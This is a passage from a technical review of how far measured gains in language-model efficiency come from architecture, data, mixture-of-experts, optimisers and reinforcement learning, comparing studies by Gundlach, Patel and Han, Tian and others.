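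Both figures are correct. Each year, an LSTM would need a larger multiple of the company's compute to match its newest model. But the company has not learned anything new, and its models improve only because it spends more. Measured against the Kaplan rule, the gain from the same models would shrink up to about 10¹⁹ FLOPs and then grow. If every innovation were scale-invariant, the size of the gain would still depend on the reference, but its growth rate would not.

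The right baseline depends on the question. A comparison with LSTMs makes sense for explaining how language models improved on those of 2012, as long as the result is not read as a rate of discovery. A prediction of how much a laboratory will gain from next year's research should use the laboratory's current method as the baseline, because a high growth rate against the LSTM is not evidence of progress over that method.

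The distinction partly resolves Anson Ho's puzzle about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs look too similar for a million-fold difference in efficiency. Both are Transformers, so the switch from the LSTM adds nothing to the gain over GPT-2. The remaining sources are the choice of model size and data, later refinements and the mixture-of-experts design. At the scale of the 2023 breakdown, the study's factors for these combine to a gain of less than tenfold. A trend measured against older methods would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two models.

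Steven Byrnes makes a similar estimate of less than tenfold since 2018, but he bases his account of these changes largely on Gundlach and colleagues, so his estimate is not independent support.

### How well the result holds up

The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 frontier. Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and adds that the scale dependence might itself change with scale. The headline figure requires an even longer extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 4.7×10²⁵ FLOPs to match the frontier Transformer. The LSTM's curve would have to stay straight for almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the data.

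Over such a distance, small errors in the exponent greatly change the estimated gain. Suppose that better-tuned LSTMs performed just as well at 3×10¹⁶ FLOPs but improved with an exponent of 0.075 instead of 0.067. If the gap is measured at the Transformer's compute, the gain at 1.3×10²² FLOPs would then be about 380 instead of 3,600. An error of that size is quite possible, since other researchers who used the same tokenizer and slightly different data found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 for Transformers alone.

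The LSTM's tuning therefore matters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed better settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has published on scaling LSTMs. The study's own subject offers a precedent, since people long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

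The researchers took some care to compare the two designs fairly, using settings from a well-known 2017 study of LSTMs and putting the same effort into tuning each design's learning rate. Many LSTMs of the period used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. Turning dropout off, as developers usually do with large datasets, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The researchers used a single-layer LSTM because two layers did worse at the smallest and largest sizes they tested.

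Other choices might still have held the LSTM back. Its training carried the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could draw on passages of 128 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. That is fair in a study of what developers gained by abandoning the old design, but the result therefore does not show how well the best possible LSTM would scale.

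They answer doubts about the fits by arguing that the results agree with other work. The Transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range that others found with the same tokenizer, but it is well below the 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found with a different tokenizer and different data. This difference affects the breakdown because the factor of 3.7 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and the factor of 352 from the new experiments, so the two assume different scaling curves for the Transformer. A shallower curve requires more compute for the same reduction in loss, so a consistent calculation might give the Chinchilla rule a larger share.

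Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the gap between LSTMs and Transformers was about 91-fold at the 2017 frontier, compared with the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 estimate by Jack Sanderson and colleagues of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs. If 10¹⁹ FLOPs was the LSTM's compute, the fitted curves give 49-fold, which agrees with that estimate. If it was the Transformer's, they give 220-fold, at least four times the estimate. The comparison supports a large gain from the Transformer but does not settle how fast the gain grows with compute.

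The study's sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which correspond to about 1.75-fold and 2.6-fold progress a year from 2012 to 2023. The low end is about 45 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure, and the high end exceeds it. The total is therefore a rough estimate, and its agreement with Ho and colleagues to within a factor of ten only weakly supports it.

The shares vary less across this range. If the whole range came from uncertainty about the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer, with the other two factors fixed, that gap would run from about 50-fold to about 3,700-fold. The scale-dependent changes would still account for 85% of the total at the low end and 91% at the high end. The conclusion would fail only if the gap were small or the study had missed large scale-invariant gains. It may have missed such gains, since its list of innovations is not exhaustive.

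In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that if larger training runs produced most of the gains, progress in software alone would be slow. Another replied that two events are too small a sample, because if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody can know what a third would do. This reply weakens any forecast about whether the next decade will bring a change as large as the Transformer. It does less to weaken the account of the past, which depends only on the sizes of the gains that occurred. The sample is arguably even smaller than two, because the Chinchilla rule corrected a published error, and a field can benefit from that correction only once.

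The study also provides little evidence about data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments with different datasets, partly because losses on different texts are hard to compare, and their 3,360-fold total includes no gain from better text. They cite one comparison in which the training efficiency of most common web datasets differed by less than a factor of three, and the best dataset gave savings of up to tenfold. It is also unknown whether such savings grow with compute, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* proposes larger runs that could test this. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is probably a better explanation than innovations whose gains depend on scale.

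## The view that better data explains most of the gains

In August 2025 Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Millidge compared two families of language models, Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025. They have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger collection that included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

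Part of Qwen3's lead comes from ordinary scaling, because training a model of the same size on more text takes more FLOPs. Millidge also offers a thought experiment that holds compute fixed. He claims that a model of GPT-4's size would do much worse on every benchmark if OpenAI had trained it on GPT-3's dataset, even if that dataset were expanded to the size GPT-4 needed. No laboratory has released such a model, so outsiders can see only the combined effect of scale and data.

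He also cites laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from AI laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions with worked answers, and they buy copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb in which models practise tasks. This spending is good evidence that laboratories value data, but it does not show how much compute the data saves, because a laboratory might buy examples to teach a skill its model would not learn from web text at any scale.

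Millidge says that he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. He proposes testing the view by training a model on each combination of 2022 or 2025 training methods and 2022 or 2025 data, with the same compute each time. He would bet heavily that the data makes the bigger difference.

### Crossing old and new methods with old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an AI podcast, and his co-author Han published a larger version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public corpus of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger and more carefully filtered.

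Patel and Han trained all 49 pairs with 3.16×10¹⁸ FLOPs each. They also traced scaling curves over five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, with at least three runs per point, and looked for the best model size at each budget. Every run used the same tokenizer. They compared models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They did not use loss because a model best predicts text that resembles its training data.

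They use these curves to estimate compute-equivalent gains, measuring performance by benchmark scores instead of loss. A 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, for example, means that a model trained on the new corpus needed only about 8.3×10¹⁷ FLOPs to match the score of one trained on the old corpus.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Gain per year (one standard deviation either side) |
|---|---|---|
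| Newer corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The 15-fold gain comes from compounding the annual rate over six years. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give 44-fold, so the two savings overlap a good deal. If each was measured from the 2019 starting point, the new recipe would add only 1.25-fold for a developer already using the new corpus, while the corpus would add about fourfold for one already using the recipe. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounts for between 52% and 92% of the combined gain, depending on which change comes first.

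Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because a sum of one effect per recipe and one per corpus explains 88% of the variance in the 49 OLMES scores. But additive effects on scores don't imply that the compute savings multiply, because a tenfold increase in compute may raise the score by different amounts at different points on the curve. Some of the remaining 12% is noise, since each pair of recipe and corpus had only one run.

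Two of the newer choices did worse than older ones. The Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, scored well below OpenWebText. It includes medical papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile's main advantage over OpenWebText is its size, but the runs in the experiment were too small to need the extra text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. A developer following the rule would use up OpenWebText at about 2.4×10¹⁹ FLOPs, just beyond the largest runs in the experiment.

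The other anomaly was the recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model. It beat GPT-2's recipe at budgets up to 3.16×10¹⁸ FLOPs but fell behind at 10¹⁹, although it had the lower loss on educational text that neither model had seen. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark scores. They had to extrapolate to estimate compute savings for both GPT-NeoX and the Pile, so those two figures are especially uncertain.

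The experiment supports Millidge's view for small training runs that use public methods and public data. It does not test the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. It also omits improvements that matter only in large models or long passages. Patel and Han think model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs workable.

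Steven Byrnes arrives at a similar division in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* from a single case. Nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. Byrnes suggests splitting this reduction into factors of 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms, 6 for cheaper hardware and 2.5 for engineering. Without hardware and engineering, which do not reduce FLOPs, data would account for 56% of the remaining saving on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes guessed these factors to fit the known total, so they add little to the evidence.

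Released models are even harder to interpret. According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's essay, DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher needed roughly a tenth of the compute that two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The commenter found no method in the Gopher paper that obviously explained the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books as the Pile, the dataset used to train the other two families. He thought undisclosed methods or better settings were also possible. The published results don't rule out either explanation.

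### Choosing text from the web

Most of the corpora that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so their experiment largely tests filtering. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared filters using larger models. They assembled a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, kept the training recipe fixed, and ran 416 experiments with different selections of text.

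DataComp-LM first compared four well-known corpora by training a model with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from each. The models' average scores on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, were 34.2 for C4, 35.0 for Dolma, 35.3 for RedPajama and 36.9 for RefinedWeb. C4 dates from 2019 and RefinedWeb from 2023, so four years of work on ordinary web corpora had raised the score by only 2.7 points.

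The best new selection, DCLM-Baseline, raised the score to 44.1, and doubling the training text then raised it to 48.9. If each doubling of compute adds about 4.8 points, the scores of the four older corpora differ by less than one doubling, and the gain from RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline equals that from about a threefold increase in compute. This rough conversion suggests that the gains from filtering came more from one technique than from steady improvement.

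That technique was to train a simple classifier to recognise useful documents and keep only the top 10%. The classifier learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text. The best examples were sample instructions with answers, together with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. In one comparison, using these examples gave a score of 41.0, against 35.7 for Wikipedia articles. Human judgements of quality were of limited help in finding good training text.

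The winning examples look rather like the tests, so the filter may only prepare the model for benchmarks rather than improve it in general. Copied test questions do not seem to explain the gain. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that openly targets benchmarks by ranking web documents by their similarity to a benchmark's own training examples. In scaling curves fitted to more than 500 models, trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs, the method cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.1 compared with DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 compared with unfiltered text. These figures imply that DCLM-Baseline itself reduces compute by a factor of only about 2.2 compared with unfiltered text. Documents chosen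 to match a different set of benchmarks also beat DCLM-Baseline, so at least part of the benefit carries over to tests that the selection did not target.

Millidge compares the improvement in models to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Ho and colleagues based their 22,000-fold estimate on loss over standard collections of text, and exercises written to teach mathematics probably do little to lower a model's loss on Wikipedia articles. Better data could therefore explain most of the progress on benchmarks but little of the 22,000-fold figure.

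### Filtering in larger training runs

Filtering leaves less text for training large models, which need a lot of it. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of the pool's 240 trillion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion under the Chinchilla rule. Developers often train on far more tokens than the rule gives, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

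Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the same pool and applied five filters. The loosest kept about half the text, and the strictest, the DCLM-Baseline procedure, kept 2%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured loss on three other collections.

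The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results than any of the five filtered versions. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped the 330-million-parameter model after enough training, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text, while a small model does not.

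The amount of compute needed for this reversal rises quickly with the size of the pool. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text gave better results, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten over a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full pool, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The pool is 24,000 times larger than their biggest sample, so the estimate could easily be off by a large factor.

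For now, filtering probably still helps at the frontier. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that versions of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 172 billion filtered tokens clearly outperformed versions trained on a random selection. But the compute saving seems to shrink as compute grows relative to the supply of text. The benchmark-matching study also found that larger models need less aggressive filtering. Patel and Han's small runs, which never used up even the smallest corpus, are close to the conditions where strict filtering helps most. Patel and Han acknowledge that their data gains might matter less in larger models, so the 12-fold figure may well be too high for a frontier laboratory.

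### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers can also have a model write new training text, such as textbook chapters, exercises or paraphrases of existing documents. One method listed in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* is to have a model rephrase texts on mathematics and general knowledge, which works better than training on the originals repeatedly. Millidge and Anson Ho both cite Microsoft's Phi models as examples of how much carefully made data can improve a small model. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, although laboratories use it widely.

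In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks synthetic data and distillation are the strongest part of the case for data, since savings of 30-fold or more could explain why models of a given ability become cheaper so quickly.

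But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. With that included, DistilBERT required 103% of BERT's compute, so a developer who wanted only the small model would have saved nothing. If a developer distilled ten such models from one large model, each would require 13% of the large model's compute, including its share of the large model's training. The saving would be 7.7-fold instead of 33-fold. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the small model's compute, so they include the full saving.

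Distillation also does little to improve the best models. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOPs, distillation lets developers match that model with less compute, but it does not help them get a better model from another 10²⁵. It therefore matters most for how quickly cheaper models catch up. By one estimate, the cost of running a model of a given quality falls threefold a year, and Byrnes thinks this is mainly because developers keep distilling small models from ever better large ones.

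Generating and checking synthetic data also takes compute that is not counted in the final training run. Ho attributes most of the gains to better data, but he is not yet convinced that its effect is large enough to explain them. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data still find very fast progress.

### Research, hired labour or compute

Even if better data explains most of the gains, that does not settle what it takes to produce better data. Designing a data filter is research in the usual sense. Li and colleagues found theirs by comparing alternatives in hundreds of training runs, and anyone can now apply it to new web pages.

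Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements in corpora are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and keeping whatever worked best. Progress in data could then speed up a great deal once AI systems do the research. *DataComp-LM* offers some support, because its ranking of ten datasets in models with 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with their ranking in models with 7 billion, and at 0.98 when the smaller models had 3 billion. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that relying on very small models is risky, since larger models did better without filters that helped the smallest one.

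Buying examples from experts is closer to hiring labour than to building a filter, because a laboratory has to buy more examples for each new skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel describes job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to draft realistic merger paperwork. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites a reported OpenAI project that paid former investment bankers to build financial models. It distinguishes data that demonstrates familiar skills to a higher standard from data that covers new skills, and expert examples can do both. Counts of laboratory staff or published papers leave out the experts who write these examples, which affects any estimate of r based on those counts.

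Other data comes largely from compute. When developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times. A program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Patel regards this as generating synthetic data, with compute as the main expense. But the model must already succeed occasionally, which is one reason laboratories still need human examples to start from.

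Patel also argues that data must be the main driver of progress because open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a public model's answers, but they cannot copy its developer's unpublished training methods in the same way. The fast catch-up does suggest that these answers are valuable. But they come from a model trained with a great deal of compute, so a competitor that learns from them benefits from that compute too. Methods also spread, since DeepSeek and Kimi K2's developer publish many of theirs.

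The balance between labour and compute may change as models improve. Forethought argues that data work so far has mostly raised the quality of training data towards what the best human experts can produce. Filters remove text far below that level, and paid demonstrations come close to it. To go beyond that level, developers would have to rely more on AI systems that think for longer to produce examples better than any person could write, and on new tasks whose answers a program can check. Each improvement would then take more compute, so Forethought expects progress to slow but not stop.

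## Which innovations gain, hold or lose value as models grow

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as training runs grow, while strict filtering of web text seems to help less. An innovation's compute-equivalent gain can rise, stay constant or fall with scale. A rising gain keeps adding to measured progress as training runs grow, whereas a constant gain adds to it only once, when developers adopt the innovation. A falling gain subtracts part of what it first added, and if it drops below 1, the new method needs more compute than the old one to reach the same performance.

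Small differences in how an innovation's gain scales with compute (C) matter because frontier runs are much larger than trial runs. Suppose an innovation has a gain of 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If the gain grows as C^0.1, it reaches 10 at 10²⁵ FLOPs. If it shrinks as C^(−0.1), it falls to 0.4, and a developer would need 2.5 times as much compute with the innovation as without it.

### Gains that look constant

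The refinements to the Transformer since 2017 are the main example of a constant gain, but Gundlach and colleagues fitted a slightly higher scaling exponent to the Modern Transformer (0.093) than to the Retro Transformer (0.089). If both trends held, the gain would grow by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute and nearly double between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOPs. Experiments over a narrow range of compute can't easily distinguish a constant gain from one that grows this slowly.

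Replacing SGD with AdamW, the common variant of Adam, gave a 1.67-fold gain that also looked constant, although the SGD runs were less stable and their curve bent slightly early on.

Other gains depend on something besides compute. Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position, improved efficiency by 44% in these experiments, while other researchers have reported gains of 10% to 70%. Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on passage length.

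### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a Transformer compares the tokens with one another and then passes every token through a feed-forward network. These networks contain most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many such networks, called experts. A small routing network scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. This lets the model have far more parameters without doing much more computation per token.

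Ling-mini-beta, a test model that Ant Group built in 2025, has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. The router picks 12 of them for each token, and one further expert processes every token. Only 0.85 billion of the model's 17.5 billion parameters are active for each token.

Gundlach and colleagues took their flat twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models from earlier studies. One found a gain of slightly less than twofold for image models, and another found substantially less. In 2023, Tay and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts and dense models scaled similarly, though their results were noisy. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may depend on scale.

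Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the gain directly, using more than 300 models. In their main experiment they kept the computation per token fixed and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256, with training budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3×10²⁰ FLOPs. The gain over a dense model rose as the share of active experts fell, and it rose with compute. Their fitted law is

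gain = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C + 0.0167 (log₂G)² − 0.117 log₂G)

Â is roughly the active share of experts plus 0.016, and G measures how finely the developer has divided the experts. These bases for the logarithms reproduce the published prediction. Because Â is less than 1, the gain grows as the exponent becomes more negative.

With 3.1% of experts active and G = 12, the law gives a gain of about 2.9 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 4.6 at 10²⁰ and 7.2 at 10²². Extrapolated below the tested range, it gives about 2 near 3×10¹⁶ FLOPs, so the flat twofold figure may be about right for small runs.

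Tian and colleagues tested the sevenfold prediction by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which used about seven times as much compute, on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01 or less, and Ling-mini-beta had the higher average benchmark score, 45.5 against 44.0. The dense model scored much higher on one set of difficult reasoning tasks, 48.0 against 35.7. This is good evidence for a large gain at that scale, but a single pair of models cannot show that the gain grows with scale.

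### Why the estimates for mixture-of-experts differ

An earlier study found much larger gains. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimated that a dense Transformer needs 20 times the compute to match a well-designed mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs, and more than 40 times to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs.

Both figures come from curves fitted to over 100 smaller runs, and the 40-fold figure deserves little confidence. It involves a dense run of more than 4×10²⁶ FLOPs, but training the largest model in those smaller runs (3.7 billion parameters) on the most tokens used (130 billion) would take only about 3×10²¹ FLOPs, even with every parameter active. The fit also predicts a loss of 1.37 for a run of 5×10²⁵ FLOPs, which is below the irreducible loss of about 1.7 to 2.0 that other researchers have estimated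 for web text, although that floor depends on the text and the tokenizer.

The 20-fold figure is harder to dismiss, but Tian and colleagues offer some reasons why theirs is lower. Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser design, with one expert in 64 active rather than one in 32. They also kept the same training settings for every budget, while Tian and colleagues adjusted them for each one. The two groups also define the fineness of the experts differently, so the same value refers to experts half as large in Tian and colleagues' study.

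Sparsity alone explains little of the gap. Under the law fitted by Tian and colleagues, halving the active share from 3.1% to about 1.6% raises the gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs only from 4.6 to about 5.5. Training settings may matter more, since poor settings could have held back the dense models in the earlier study, but neither group isolated this effect.

An experiment's design can reverse the apparent trend. In 2022 Clark and colleagues predicted that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models above about a trillion parameters. But they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, and mixture-of-experts models need more text than dense ones to do well. Under the rules fitted by Tian and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs should get about 34 billion tokens and a dense one about 22 billion. If the dataset stays fixed as models grow, both kinds become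 undertrained, but this hurts the performance of mixture-of-experts models more.

In both later studies, the gain grows slowly with compute, though the estimates of its size differ. It rises by about 26% per tenfold increase in compute under Tian and colleagues' law, and by about 15% on average if it goes from 20 to 40 between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOPs. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises 2.4-fold over the same interval.

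The gain from mixture-of-experts grows with scale, but Forethought seems to overstate this by calling the gain strongly scale-dependent. With fivefold annual growth in training compute, larger runs would raise the gain by only 10% to 18% a year. Most of the gain comes when a developer first adopts the design.

### Optimisers

AdamW scales each parameter's adjustment separately, according to that parameter's recent error signals. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and rebalances the whole adjustment so that a few directions do not dominate it. Developers of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train models twice as fast as AdamW.

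Most of those claims rest on a badly tuned AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) doubled AdamW's speed on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe. They then carefully tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers and compared them. They measured each optimiser's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number that optimiser used.

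The best optimisers, including Muon, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon-type optimisers also do up to 10% more computation per step, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold speedup. The largest Muon model scored no better than the AdamW model on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 against 67.15. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

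The effect of compute on the gain depends on how developers spend it. When Wen, Hall and colleagues trained a model of fixed size on more text, the advantage of Muon-type optimisers grew. A developer who spends extra compute on longer training could therefore see the gain rise, even though it falls when the compute goes into a larger model.

The decline may also result from how training settings are chosen. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and two similar optimisers sped up training about 1.4-fold between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the gain stayed constant only when the researchers rescaled the training settings by a particular rule as the models grew. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW at five model sizes from 100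 million to 4 billion parameters, a speed-up of 1.11- to 1.18-fold.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the original benchmark, supports this explanation. It examines weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. In many layers the size of the parameter matrix hardly affects the model's output, so the effect of each update depends on how much it changes the matrix's direction. Weight decay controls that change only indirectly, through the matrix's size. The paper's method, Hyperball, keeps the size fixed and sets the change in direction directly.

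At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was about 10% faster than AdamW, and Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster. The advantage grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Both of those runs used hand-chosen settings, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the tuned benchmark. It still suggests that Muon's advantage need not disappear at 7 billion parameters, despite the prediction that it would.

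Loss may not be the right measure either, because developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that AdamW does better than Muon after this further training once the initial training has used enough text. The reversal came at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters in larger models.

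*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports a contrary result, so the evidence on finished models is mixed. It compares models with 1.2 billion parameters, initially trained on eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. After further training, the best model initially trained with Muon scored 33.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, and the best initially trained with AdamW scored 27.8%. When the initial training used only the recommended amount of text, the best scores were almost equal.

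### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the past few years. It thinks the gain probably grows with scale, mainly because the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 independent attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, only about 1% of the tasks will produce any success to reinforce. If a better model has a 1 in 1,000 chance, about 63% of them will, and at 1 in 100 nearly all will. A modest improvement in the starting model can therefore determine whether training barely works or works well. Easier tasks would lower the ability required, so there is probably no single model size below which the method fails.

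Forethought adds that reinforcement learning on small models levels off at much lower performance than on larger models with more initial training. Below some scale, it also seems to teach too narrow a range of behaviours. These observations are suggestive, but nobody has published a clean measurement of the gain from reinforcement learning at different amounts of compute.

It is hard to measure how the value of reinforcement learning changes with model size. Its main benefit is probably improvement on tasks unlike those in the training, and there is no agreed way to measure that. It also comes last, so its results depend on the data and on every earlier stage of training. Researchers would have to control for all of these to compare models of different sizes fairly.

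A plateau can also leave the compute-equivalent gain undefined. If the old method levels off below the new method's performance, no amount of compute will let it catch up. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training compute. That may be a useful average for the models compared, but it does not show whether the gain would be larger or smaller at another scale.

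### Directions of change compared

The table covers the changes discussed so far. For most of them, the tests stop far below the compute of frontier training runs.

| Innovation | Range tested | Change in gain with scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | LSTMs below 10¹⁷ FLOPs | Rises about 2.4-fold per tenfold increase in compute |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | Calculated from a scaling law | Falls until about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, then rises |
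| Mixture-of-experts | 10¹⁸ to 3×10²⁰ FLOPs, plus one larger matched pair | Rises about 15–26% per tenfold increase in compute |
| Transformer refinements since 2017 | Up to 29 million parameters | Roughly constant, perhaps rising slowly |
| SGD to AdamW | Small Transformers | Roughly constant |
| AdamW to Muon, standard weight decay | 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters | Falls with model size, rises with amount of text |
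| AdamW to Muon, rescaled settings | 0.19 to 1.4 billion parameters | Roughly constant |
| Strict filtering of web text | 15 million to about 1 billion parameters | Falls, and can reverse when text is scarce |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | No clean measurement | Probably rises |

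## Whether the competing breakdowns add up

An innovation's gain depends on the size of the training run, so researchers who measure at different scales can divide algorithmic progress differently and all be correct. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small LSTMs and Transformers to a frontier run and attributed 88% of the gain to two scale-dependent changes. Patel and Han tested each combination of old and new training recipes and old and new text in small runs, and data accounts for at least half of the gain they found. These are percentages of different totals, because the studies also measure performance differently and have different starting points.

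Two further estimates help to show how much these choices matter. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a statistical model to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With y as the score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, and C as training compute, their model is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

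Increasing compute tenfold has an effect of 0.79, so dividing any effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives its compute-equivalent gain. The period effect between the first year of the data and the last nine months is 0.69, equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute for the field as a whole.

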